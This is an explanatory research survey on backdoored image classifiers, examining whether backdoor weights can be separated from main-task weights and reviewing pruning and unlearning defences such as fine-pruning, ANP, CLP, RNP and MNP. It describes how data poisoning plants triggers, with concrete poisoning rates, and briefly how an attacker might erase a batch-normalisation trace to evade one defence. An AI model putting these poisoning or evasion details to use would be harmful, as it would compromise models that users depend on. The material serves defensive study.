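# Parameter decoupling in backdoored neural networks: can backdoor weights be separated from main-task weights?

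## Backdoors and what it means to separate their weights

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The network answers ordinary inputs as its user expects, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker chose. Attackers get the opportunity because many users pay a cloud service to train their models, download a finished model, or collect data they cannot fully check. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave one of the earliest demonstrations. They backdoored a traffic-sign detector, stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

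A user who tests a backdoored network on ordinary inputs finds nothing wrong, so many defences look inside the network instead. A trained network consists of many numbers, called parameters or weights. Defenders might hope that some weights are used for the task the user wanted (the main task) and others for the attacker's (the backdoor task). They could then delete the backdoor weights and keep the rest of the network.

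### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. Suppose an attacker picks 5,000 of the training images at random, pastes a small black-and-white square into the corner of each, and changes their labels to "aeroplane". The square is the trigger, "aeroplane" is the target label, and the poisoning rate is 10%. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rate and target class by default. Training then proceeds as usual on the mixture, and the attacker does not need to change the network's design.

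The network learns to tell cats from lorries using the 45,000 untouched photographs. The other 5,000 show objects of every class, all given the same label, and have only the square in common, which is far easier to learn than the look of a cat. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tracked both tasks in a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier. After ten passes through the data, the network classified 71% of ordinary images correctly but already gave the target label to essentially every triggered one. By the end of training, it classified 94% of ordinary images correctly and gave the target label to 100% of triggered ones.

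Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, write the attacker's aim compactly. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, the network $f$ should satisfy

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(B(x)) = c(y),$$

where $B$ inserts the trigger and $c$ gives the label the attacker wants. In the example $c$ is constant, since every triggered image becomes an aeroplane. Gu and colleagues also tried a version in which each triggered digit $i$ becomes $i+1$.

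Training pursues both halves of this aim at once by minimising a single loss:

$$L(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta),\,y)\big]}_{\text{main task}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_b}\big[\ell(f(B(x);\theta),\,t)\big]}_{\text{backdoor task}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of all the network's parameters, $D_c$ is the clean examples, $D_b$ is the examples that the attacker poisoned, $t$ is the target label, and $\ell$ is the error on one example. Averaging over the pooled data would multiply the two terms by 0.9 and 0.1, which doesn't affect anything below. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) sets out the same two-term loss, but gives each task its own subset of $\theta$ and allows the subsets to overlap.

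Both terms contain the same $\theta$. At each training step a weight moves according to the sum of two gradients, one from each task:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \nabla L_{\text{main}}(\theta) + \nabla L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta)$$

This expression neither reserves a weight for one task nor requires the tasks to share weights. Whether a trained network keeps the tasks' weights separate depends on how training turned out, so it can only be established by examining trained networks.

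In Gu and colleagues' account, an attacker who could choose the architecture would add a second network trained only to detect the trigger, and a final layer that overrides the normal output whenever the detector fires. The backdoor would then have its own weights, and disconnecting the detector would remove it. But the user usually fixes the architecture, so the attacker has to fit the detector into the weights of the one network available. Researchers disagree about how much of the two-network separation remains in that single network.

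### Triggers, measures and operations

Three triggers recur in the experiments. The BadNets trigger is a fixed patch, like the square above. The Blended trigger, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), is a faint second picture $k$ laid over the whole image $x$ according to $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. Chen, Liu and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise as the second picture. The WaNet trigger bends the image slightly along a smooth, fixed distortion field, without adding content. Nguyen and Tran found that networks trained on warped images alone tended to learn stray pixel artefacts instead of the warp, so they also trained on images with other random warps and correct labels.

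Attacks and defences are evaluated on two metrics. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. WaNet reached 94.15% clean accuracy and 99.55% ASR on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. A defender wants to preserve clean accuracy and bring ASR near zero. Reporting only one of them is not very informative, since a network damaged to the point of guessing also has a low ASR.

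A neuron computes its activation by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passing it through a simple non-linear function. Image classifiers group neurons into channels. All neurons in a channel apply the same small block of weights, called a filter, at different positions in the image. Pruning means removing neurons, and in convolutional networks this usually means removing whole channels. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), for example, defines "pruning a neuron" as reducing a layer's output channels by one. A backdoor neuron is a neuron or channel whose removal lowers the ASR much more than it lowers clean accuracy.

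Fine-tuning briefly trains the existing weights further, typically on a small clean dataset at a low learning rate. Unlearning adjusts $\theta$ to raise the loss on some dataset. Lin and colleagues distinguish clean unlearning, which uses ordinary inputs, from poison unlearning, which uses triggered ones. By default, they stop when performance on the task being unlearned is poor, for instance when clean accuracy or ASR has fallen to 10%, which is about chance level with ten classes.

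### Four claims about the two tasks

The claim that a backdoor is separate from the main task can mean at least two things, and the claim that the two are entangled can mean two more. Papers switch between these meanings, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

Set separation is the claim that the main task and the backdoor task depend on different parameters, with little or no overlap. To show it, an experimenter removes parameters and plots clean accuracy and ASR. Liu and colleagues describe three expected phases when the experimenter starts with the neurons least active on clean inputs. At first neither measure changes, because those neurons serve neither task. Then the ASR collapses while clean accuracy holds, which is the evidence for separation. Finally, clean accuracy falls too. Finding neurons that fire only on triggered images is weaker evidence, because a neuron can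 fire without the network's output depending on it. The strict form of the claim also requires the backdoor to keep working after the main-task parameters are removed.

Directional separation is the claim that the two tasks correspond to different directions of change in weight space, the space with one axis per parameter, even if they use the same parameters. Consider a toy network with two weights, whose main-task loss is $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$ and whose backdoor loss is $(w_1 - w_2 - 1)^2$. Training settles at $w_1 = 1.5$, $w_2 = 0.5$, where both losses are zero. Setting either weight to zero raises both losses, so pruning can't remove the backdoor without harming the main task. But the gradient of the main-task loss always lies along $(1, 1)$, which is perpendicular to the direction of the backdoor gradient, $(1, -1)$. Subtracting $(0.5, -0.5)$ from the trained weights gives $w_1 = w_2 =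 1$, which keeps the main-task loss at zero and raises the backdoor loss from 0 to 1.

An experimenter can look for this in a real network by measuring the angle between the two tasks' gradients. Zhang and colleagues report 78.79 degrees for the BadNets attack at the end of training, and they count anything from about 70 degrees as orthogonal, though the word strictly means 90. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) use a more direct test in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*. They train the backdoored network a little further on triggered examples, record the change in its weights, and subtract a scaled copy of that change from the original weights. A change in weights produced by fine-tuning on a task is called a task vector. If the ASR falls and clean accuracy stays the same, the subtracted direction was mostly specific to the backdoor, even if it involved many weights.

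Set separation implies directional separation, since two changes that have no weights in common are perpendicular. The toy network shows that the converse is false.

Backdoor parameters are statistically coupled to benign ones when the two look alike on every measure a defender can compute, so she cannot pick out the backdoor. In *Lockdown*, Huang, Hu and colleagues observed this in federated learning, in which many clients update a shared model on their own data and a server averages the updates. They measured the norm of each channel's weights and its Lipschitz constant, a bound on how strongly the channel can respond to a change in its input. Some pruning defences rely on backdoor channels being outliers on such measures, but in the federated model all the channels fell within a narrow band. This result shows statistical coupling, but it does not show that the channels are related in function,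 because two channels can have equal norms and do unrelated work.

Functional overlap is the claim that the same parameters contribute to both tasks, so removing them harms both. Pruning supports this claim if ASR and clean accuracy fall together regardless of the pruning order. If they fall together in one particular order, the ranking used to choose that order may be poor. Lin and colleagues provide less direct evidence: the neurons whose weights change most under clean unlearning also tend to change most under poison unlearning. This is consistent with functional overlap but doesn't prove it, because clean unlearning can ruin main-task performance by amplifying a neuron that the main task didn't depend on. Lin and colleagues partly explain the pattern in a similar way.

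Functional overlap contradicts set separation but is compatible with directional separation, and the toy network has both functional overlap and directional separation. A claim of separation or overlap means little unless it specifies the unit (weight, neuron or channel), because two tasks could share every neuron in a layer and still use different weights inside each one. Lin and colleagues, for example, select whole neurons as strongly backdoor-related but set to zero only the individual weights that changed most within them, reasoning that the neurons may also contribute to clean accuracy.

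### Separate weights that nobody can find

A researcher who planted the backdoor has the trigger, so she can remove one channel at a time, measure the ASR after each removal, and list the backdoor neurons. A defender normally has only the network and a small amount of clean data (5% of the dataset in Lin and colleagues' experiments, 1% of the training data in Li and colleagues' standard case). Without the trigger, she cannot measure the ASR.

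A defender without triggered examples cannot distinguish a channel that carries the backdoor from one that does nothing, because removing either leaves clean accuracy unchanged. She can prune both kinds, but Liu and colleagues point out that she cannot tell when the backdoor fails. She can only keep pruning until clean accuracy starts to fall and hope that the backdoor has failed by then. She also cannot use poison unlearning, which requires triggered examples. Statistical coupling removes the one remaining clue, because the backdoor weights no longer look unusual. Huang and colleagues judge that identifying the poisoned parameters after federated training is "hard, if not impossible".

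So set separation can hold in a network without being useful to its defender. The same is true of separate directions. Abdelraheem and colleagues distinguish defenders who have the trigger from those who don't, and a defender without it must first reconstruct a substitute trigger before there is anything to subtract. An experiment that uses the real trigger can establish that separate weights or directions exist, but a further experiment without it is needed to test whether a defender could find them.

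### Why the answer matters

Retraining from scratch on trustworthy data would remove any backdoor of this kind, but users outsourced the training or downloaded the model to avoid training it themselves. Abdelraheem and colleagues consider retraining prohibitively expensive for the largest models. The practical alternative is to remove the backdoor from the trained network, and how much this harms main-task performance depends on how the main task and the backdoor task share the weights.

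Liu and colleagues measured how much pruning a backdoor reduces clean accuracy in a speech recogniser for spoken digits. With an ordinary backdoor, pruning cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 77% to 13% and lowered clean accuracy by 4%. They then built a second version that confined both tasks to the same neurons. Pruning it enough to get the same protection lowered clean accuracy by 55%, which would make the recogniser useless for most purposes. If the tasks share neurons but differ in direction, a defender may still be able to remove the backdoor by subtraction. If they also share a direction, any edit that removes the backdoor damages the model too.

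## The independence argument for two sets of weights

Several defences take set separation as their starting point. Their designers write a backdoored network's parameters as the union of a main-task set and a backdoor set, and they justify the split by what a backdoor is meant to do. Li and colleagues gave the version that two later papers took up. It appears in their paper on Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), a defence that exposes suspect channels by making the network forget ordinary images and then relearn them. In the notation used above, their training loss is

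$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{main}}(\theta_c) + L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta_b), \qquad \theta = \theta_c \cup \theta_b,$$

where $\theta_c$ is the main-task neurons and $\theta_b$ the backdoor neurons. Each term now depends only on its own set. Taken literally, this means that the network would classify ordinary images just as well without any weight outside $\theta_c$, and that the trigger would still work without any weight outside $\theta_b$. Since training reserves no weight for either task, the equation is really a hypothesis about the network that comes out of it.

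The argument for the hypothesis takes up one sentence of the RNP paper. Spelled out, it has three steps:

1. An attacker designs a backdoor so that the network still performs normally on ordinary inputs.
2. So the main task and the backdoor task are highly independent.
3. So the parameters divide into $\theta_c$ and $\theta_b$.

Li and colleagues join the first two steps with "i.e.", treating two different claims as one. Going from independent tasks to divided parameters needs a separate argument.

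### Where the citations lead

The RNP paper cites *Neural Attention Distillation* for the independence of the tasks and *BadNets* for the attacker's design goal. The two-task loss had appeared earlier in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. The six researchers who wrote both *Neural Attention Distillation* and *Anti-Backdoor Learning* also worked on RNP.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, wrote the two-task loss over a single undivided $\theta$. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned examples separately. The loss on poisoned examples fell much faster under every attack, and for six of them it was almost zero after two passes through the data. Their training procedure uses this gap to set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which are probably poisoned, and later raises the loss on those examples while lowering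 it on the rest. Against BadNets, it achieved 86.11% clean accuracy and 3.04% ASR, compared with 85.43% and 100% for ordinary training.

So a network learns the two tasks at different speeds, and it can end up with the main task and without the backdoor. The tasks are independent in that sense, but this doesn't show which weights hold either task, since the unlearning stage can change any weight. The two-task view doesn't require two sets of weights either. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) contains the same loss, again over one undivided $\theta$.

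The paper cited for independence, *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), presents another defence. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on a little clean data, then trains the original so that its internal activation maps match the copy's. Across six attacks, this cut the average ASR from 99% to 7% and lowered clean accuracy from 83.5% to 80.8%. Evidently, a defence can remove most of a backdoor's effect while keeping most of the main-task accuracy. But this defence can also change every weight in the network, so its success is equally consistent with the two tasks using separate directions in weight space and with their using separate sets of weights.

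Li, Lyu and colleagues write of "benign" and "backdoored" neurons, but they suspect that the two are not cleanly separated. Fine-pruning, the defence that removes neurons inactive on clean inputs, only lowered the average ASR to 67% in their tests. They speculated that the last convolutional layer had too few neurons, "indicating a high mixing of benign neurons and backdoored neurons".

*BadNets* gives solid support for the design goal. Gu and colleagues assumed that the user tests the finished network on held-out images and rejects it if accuracy falls below a threshold, so an attacker has to preserve clean accuracy. For handwritten digits, they trained 90 backdoored networks, one for each way of turning a digit into a different digit, and the error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above an honest network's. On traffic signs, average accuracy was 90.0% for the honest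 detector and between 87.1% and 90.2% for three backdoored ones. But when the trigger was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

Gu and colleagues also examined the filters and neuron activations in their networks, which is the closest the cited works come to direct evidence about weights. In two digit-recognition networks, some first-layer filters appeared to be dedicated to the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer seemed to fire only when the trigger was present.

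They then tried to strengthen the backdoor by multiplying those neurons' input weights by up to 100 before retraining the later layers on Swedish signs. They expected little effect on clean images. At a factor of 100, accuracy on triggered signs fell from 61.6% to 30.8%, as intended, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%. Either the neurons already fired weakly on clean images, or they began to once amplified. In both cases, we can't assume that scaling these neurons' weights will leave the main task unaffected.

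### Unchanged accuracy and independent tasks

The design goal is for a backdoored network to score about the same on clean images as an honest one. Set separation concerns what happens to a single network when someone deletes part of it. Two networks can reach the same accuracy with quite different weights, so equal scores don't show that the backdoored network has an intact main-task portion separate from the backdoor.

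Gu and colleagues' attack, which makes a network classify each triggered digit $i$ as $i+1$, also shows directly that unchanged accuracy doesn't imply independent tasks. The backdoored network's average error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of a network without the backdoor. Its error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, was 0.56%. But to classify a triggered 7 as an 8, the network has to recognise the 7, so it must either contain a second digit recogniser or reuse the first.

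Training doesn't have to produce the second recogniser. If the network reuses the first, the backdoor depends on the main task, but not the reverse. An attack with one fixed target label has less need to reuse the first recogniser, because the network can output "aeroplane" without identifying anything in the picture except the trigger. The independence of the two tasks therefore depends partly on the attacker's choice of backdoor, and clean accuracy doesn't show how independent they are.

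### What the three versions allow to overlap

The RNP split lets $\theta_c$ and $\theta_b$ intersect. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, handled the overlap differently. (They are a separate group, and their method, MNP, looks for filters that are large relative to their importance for the main task.) They started with three sets,

$$\theta = \theta_c \cup \theta_b \cup \theta_{sh},$$

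where $\theta_{sh}$ is the neurons that both tasks share. They then assumed that $\theta_{sh}$ "can be omitted", on the ground that the tasks are highly independent, and cited *BadNets* for this. So the independence argument has a heavier job here than in RNP. It has to show that the shared set is negligible, and unchanged clean accuracy can't show that.

Their own measurements cause trouble for the assumption almost at once. Li, Jiang and Yi set one filter at a time to zero and recorded how much the loss rose on ordinary inputs and on triggered ones. For some filters both losses rose. They called these filters "hybrid" and kept the hypothesis by moving it to a smaller unit: a hybrid filter contains many weights, some of which serve the main task and others the backdoor. (They call these smaller units neurons, although most of the literature uses that word for something closer to a whole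 channel.)

The measurement rules out the original hypothesis but doesn't test the refined one, which might be right. Zeroing a whole filter gives the same result whether the tasks divide the weights inside it or share them.

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning*, applied the split to federated learning. In their defence, MASA, the server unlearns the main task in each client's model and rejects the models whose loss rises unusually high. They write $\theta^* = \theta_M \cup \theta_B$, with $M$ for the main task and $B$ for the backdoor, and cite *Neural Attention Distillation* and the RNP paper for the tasks' independence. Like RNP, they allow the two sets to intersect. But they do so in a section headed "Parameter coupling in backdoored models", where they warn that removing parameters that influence both tasks can seriously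 damage the main task.

In the same paragraph, Xu and colleagues report an earlier observation that backdoor parameters have a negligible effect on how the network processes clean data. If a weight in the overlap matters to the main task, that effect isn't negligible, so the observation can only describe backdoor weights outside the overlap. We can't tell from the union how many of those there are.

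If the two sets can overlap without restriction, any network's weights can be written as their union, for any two tasks. Setting $\theta_c = \theta_b = \theta$ gives $\theta = \theta_c \cup \theta_b$, and the split loss reduces to the ordinary two-task loss. The equation therefore holds even when every weight serves both tasks.

The claim only has content if it puts a limit on the overlap, for instance on the share of backdoor weights that the main task also needs:

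$$r = \frac{|\theta_c \cap \theta_b|}{|\theta_b|}$$

Set separation is the claim that $r$ is close to zero. Because backdoor sets can be small, $r$ is a fraction of the backdoor set rather than of the whole network. Suppose that 50 of a network's 5,000 channels serve the backdoor, and that the main task needs all 50. Then $r = 1$, and a defender can't remove any backdoor channel without harming the main task, even though the overlap is only 1% of the network.

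In MNP, Li, Jiang and Yi reason that a filter's importance to the main task should grow with the size of its main-task weights. If the filter also holds weights that serve only the backdoor, the total size of its weights will be larger than its importance suggests, and a defender can look for this excess. The excess comes entirely from backdoor weights that the main task doesn't use, so it disappears if the two sets are identical, even though the weights can still be described as their union.

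### The same behaviour with different weights

Even if the tasks are independent in behaviour, they don't necessarily use different weights, as a constructed classifier with two weights shows.

Let $p$ be an ordinary feature of the input, either 0 or 2, and let $t$ now stand for the trigger, 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The classifier computes the score

$$s = p + 2t - 1$$

and answers with the target class when $s$ is positive. Without the trigger, $p = 0$ gives $-1$ and $p = 2$ gives $1$, so the ordinary feature alone decides the answer. With the trigger, the score is positive whatever $p$ is. This is a textbook backdoor, and $p$ and $t$ make separate, additive contributions to the score, which is about as independent as two tasks can be.

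Now build the classifier in two ways. In version A the inputs are $(p, t)$ and the weights are $(1, 2)$. In version B the inputs are the mixtures $(p+t,\; p-t)$ and the weights are $(1.5, -0.5)$. Multiplying out version B gives

$$1.5(p+t) - 0.5(p-t) - 1 = p + 2t - 1,$$

so the two versions compute the same score on every input, and no test of behaviour can tell them apart, even one that uses the trigger. The table gives the scores after various edits. It leaves out triggered inputs with $p = 2$, since those belong to the target class anyway.

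| Version and edit | Weights | $p=0$, no trigger | $p=2$, no trigger | $p=0$, trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as trained | (1, 2) | −1 | 1 | 1 | both tasks work |
| A, delete second weight | (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | −1 | only the backdoor is gone |
| A, delete first weight | (0, 2) | −1 | −1 | 1 | only the main task is gone |
| B, as trained | (1.5, −0.5) | −1 | 1 | 1 | both tasks work |
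| B, delete second weight | (1.5, 0) | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | both tasks still work |
| B, delete first weight | (0, −0.5) | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | both tasks are gone |
| B, subtract (1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 1 | −1 | only the backdoor is gone |

Version A satisfies set separation in its strictest form. In version B, a defender who prunes can delete either the weight that neither task needs, which achieves nothing, or the weight that both tasks need, which ruins the classifier. She can't move to a smaller unit, as Li, Jiang and Yi did with hybrid filters, because the units are already single weights.

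The backdoor in version B is still removable. For any weights $(w_1, w_2)$, the score is

$$s = (w_1 + w_2)\,p + (w_1 - w_2)\,t - 1.$$

The main task depends only on the sum of the weights, and the trigger acts only through their difference. Removing the component of $(1.5, -0.5)$ that lies along $(1, -1)$ leaves $(0.5, 0.5)$. The sum is still 1 and the difference is 0, so the score is $p - 1$, the same as version A's after pruning. This is directional separation without set separation, as in the toy network described earlier. Version A shows that identical behaviour can come with either arrangement, so behaviour alone can't establish which one a network has.

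Version B's inputs are mixed by hand, but training could produce a similar mixture in a deep network, where each layer's inputs are the learned outputs of the layer before. The loss is the same for both versions. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, doesn't favor either version, because the sum of squared weights is 5 in both if version B's inputs are divided by $\sqrt{2}$ and its weights multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$. The non-linear functions in a real network, which act on one neuron at a time, may encourage training to give each feature its own neuron, but that would have to be shown on trained networks.

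A better objection is that separation may exist in another layer. If an earlier layer computed $p+t$ and $p-t$ from separate signals for $p$ and $t$, a defender could cut the connections from $t$ there without changing version B's final weights. The example only shows that a backdoor can be inseparable in a given layer. The whole network is inseparable by pruning only if the mixing is present throughout. Gu and colleagues' networks suggest that the layer matters, since the apparent trigger filters were visible in the first layer for digits but not for traffic signs.

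### The split as a working approximation

The defenders' best reply is that the argument didn't need a proof. Li and colleagues claimed only a "high level" of independence and allowed for overlap. On this reading, the split between the two sets of weights is a working approximation, to be judged by pruning networks and observing the results.

The reply is stronger than it may look, because pruning requires much less than the equation states. A defender only needs some weights that are necessary for the backdoor but not for the main task, even if the two tasks share other weights and the backdoor can't work without them. In the attack that turns $i$ into $i+1$, the backdoor may well reuse the whole digit recogniser, which would make $r$ large. But if the part that detects the trigger has its own weights, removing only those would disable the backdoor and leave the recogniser intact.

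On CIFAR-10, RNP reduced the average ASR over twelve attacks from 96% to 5% while lowering clean accuracy by only about 1.4 percentage points. Unlike *Neural Attention Distillation*, RNP removes whole filters and leaves the others unchanged, so this result is evidence about sets of weights, not only about directions.

That evidence supports the split in the networks where pruning worked. It gives little support to the independence argument, which fails to predict where pruning stops working. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RNP has no theoretical guarantee, that it loses too much clean accuracy on lightweight architectures such as EfficientNet, and that it works poorly when the poisoning rate is 1% or less, because the backdoor neurons are then "much easier to hide within clean neurons". Yet the premise about clean accuracy should be safest at low poisoning rates, since Gu and colleagues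 found that the error on clean digits rose with the proportion of backdoored images. If the weights separated because the main task was left undisturbed, lightly poisoned networks should be the easiest to prune, but for RNP they are among the hardest.

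## Pruning results that support separate backdoor neurons

The best evidence for set separation comes from experiments that delete neurons and change nothing else. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) deleted two neurons from the second layer of a backdoored four-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. This brought the ASR to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. They also deleted 233 of the 4,810 neurons they counted in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. This cut the ASR of a Blended attack from 100% to 0.46%, while clean accuracy went from 94.82% to 93.44%.

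If the backdoor had depended only on neurons that the main task also needed, pruning could not have removed it without harming the main task. The practical difficulty is finding the backdoor neurons without access to the trigger, and pruning defences differ mainly in how they identify these neurons.

### Neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs

In fine-pruning, Liu and colleagues deleted the least active neurons in the last convolutional layer until clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. They reasoned that a backdoor uses spare capacity, so its neurons should be among those that are inactive on the main task.

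They tried this on three networks: a face recogniser with sunglasses as the trigger, the spoken-digit recogniser described earlier, and a traffic-sign detector for which any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. Pruning alone reduced the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Fine-pruning, which adds a fine-tuning stage, brought the three rates to 0%, 2% and 29%.

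The attack success rate collapsed only after pruning removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. Many of those neurons were also inactive on triggered inputs, so inactivity on clean inputs is only a rough sign that a neuron serves the backdoor.

Fine-tuning without pruning gives a second, less direct test. A neuron that outputs zero on every clean input gets no gradient from clean data, so fine-tuning should not change it or any backdoor it carries. This roughly matches the result for the traffic-sign detector, whose ASR only fell from 99% to 92%, and partly matches the result for the speech recogniser, whose ASR fell from 77% to 44%. But in the face recogniser, fine-tuning alone cut the ASR from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning must have changed something the backdoor relied on, most likely weights that the network also uses for clean faces. Pruning the neurons least active on clean inputs had also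 disabled this attack, so the face backdoor probably had some neurons of its own and also depended on shared weights.

### Neurons that react too strongly

A backdoor neuron may be quiet on clean images and still have a strong effect once it fires. Wu and Wang's method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), tries to make such neurons fire without the trigger. It scales each neuron's weights $w$ and bias $b$ slightly, so that the neuron's output becomes

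$$h = \phi\big((1+\delta)\,w^\top h_{\text{prev}} + (1+\xi)\,b\big), \qquad \delta, \xi \in [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon],$$

where $h_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous layer's output and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. The method searches for the values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ that do the most damage on clean images. Wu and Wang found that backdoored networks made more errors than a benign one under the same $\varepsilon$, and that most of these errors went to the attacker's target class. The perturbation had set off the backdoor on images that contained no trigger.

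To decide which neurons to delete, ANP gives each of the $n$ neurons a mask between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\, L(m\odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the loss on clean data and $\odot$ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by that neuron's number. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, and the second pushes down the masks of neurons that make it fragile. The algorithm starts with every mask at 1 and repeats three steps:

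1. Draw a batch of clean images and a random starting value for each $\delta$ and $\xi$.
2. Move each $\delta$ and $\xi$ one step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clip them to the allowed range.
3. Adjust the masks to lower the combined loss, and clip them to $[0,1]$.

After 2,000 rounds, ANP deletes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and restores the others to full strength. Wu and Wang set $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.2$ and used 500 clean images. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from at least 93% to below 1% in five cases and to 4% in the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on average, without fine-tuning.

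General damage to the network is unlikely to explain why pruning broke the backdoor. When ANP searched for the worst perturbation in ten steps instead of one, it deleted 296 neurons from the Blended network instead of 233, but the ASR only fell to 31%. Deleting more neurons weakened the backdoor less, so the effect depended on which neurons were deleted.

Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) also looks for oversensitive neurons, but it needs no data at all. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, start from the idea that a small trigger has to produce a large change somewhere in the network. A channel's Lipschitz constant, which limits how strongly it can respond to a change in the image, is hard to compute exactly, but for channel $k$ in layer $l$ it can't exceed

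$$\big\|w_k^{(l)}\big\|\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big),$$

where $w_k^{(l)}$ is the channel's own weights and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the most that layer $i$ can stretch its input. All channels in a layer share the product, so CLP drops it. It reshapes each channel's weights into a matrix $W_k^{(l)}$ and deletes the channel if

$$\sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big) > \mu^{(l)} + u\,s^{(l)},$$

where $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\sigma(W_k^{(l)})$ over the layer, and $u$ is the only setting the defender has to choose.

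Zheng and colleagues passed the same images through a BadNets-infected ResNet-18 with and without the trigger. The channels whose outputs changed most usually had unusually high Lipschitz bounds. This links the bound to the trigger, but a channel with a high bound could be responding to image changes that matter for ordinary classification. The rule also can't identify channels to prune when no channel's bound stands out, as in the federated models that Huang and colleagues measured.

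Li, Jiang and Yi later tested CLP on ten attacks. CLP cut the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 1.34% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. On three more advanced attacks, two of which work on the network's internal features, it left the ASR at 59% to 66% and lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 13 points. In those networks, CLP deleted channels that the main task needed and missed much of the backdoor.

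### Two-peaked activations and oversized filters

The four researchers behind CLP also looked at neurons' pre-activations, the values that a neuron computes before applying its non-linear function. Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), took the largest such value in each channel for each image. In a typical benign neuron, clean and triggered images gave almost the same bell-shaped distribution. In a typical backdoor neuron, the triggered images formed a second peak. At poisoning rate $\rho$, they modelled the values over the whole training set as a mixture,

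$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2) + \rho\,\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu,\hat\sigma^2),$$

in which the clean mean $\mu$ and the triggered mean $\hat\mu$ are far apart only for backdoor neurons.

A defender who holds the poisoned training set can look for the two peaks directly. After she rescales every neuron's values to the same variance, a single bell curve has the highest possible entropy, so she deletes the neurons whose entropy is unusually low. A defender with only the network and some clean images has to use an indirect trace. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance that each channel had during training, when some of the images carried the trigger. She computes the same statistics on clean images and deletes the neurons for which the two disagree most. (An attacker who controls the finished network could probably erase this trace by recomputing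 the stored statistics on clean data, without removing the backdoor.)

With 500 clean images and no fine-tuning, this second method reduced the ASR of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from between 94% and 100% to an average of 3%, while average clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points. For one of these attacks, the version of BadNets that shifts every class to the next one, ASR fell from 93.89% to 0.72% and clean accuracy from 94.60% to 94.25%. So even a backdoor that probably reuses the main-task recogniser can have a part that a defender can prune.

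Like CLP, the method flags neurons that lie more than $u$ standard deviations above their layer's mean, with $u = 3$ on CIFAR-10. In any set of numbers, at most a fraction $1/(1+u^2)$ can lie that far above the mean, so with $u = 3$ the method can delete at most a tenth of a layer. The small number of deletions is thus partly due to the threshold, and the informative result is that deleting so few neurons is enough to remove the backdoor.

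MNP, which looks for oversized filters, also fixes the number in advance. Li, Jiang and Yi deleted 30 filters from each network, less than 1% of Wu and Wang's count for the same architecture. They chose them as follows:

1. Train a copy of the network to do badly on clean images, with a penalty on large weights. This shrinks main-task weights faster than backdoor weights.
2. Give each filter in the copy a mask between 0 and 1. Minimise the clean loss plus a penalty on each filter's norm times its mask, so that large filters are turned down unless clean images need them.
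3. Give each filter in the original network a second mask between 1 and 2, and reverse the sign of the penalty. This raises the masks of filters that are critical to clean accuracy.
4. Add each filter's two masks and delete the filters with the lowest totals.

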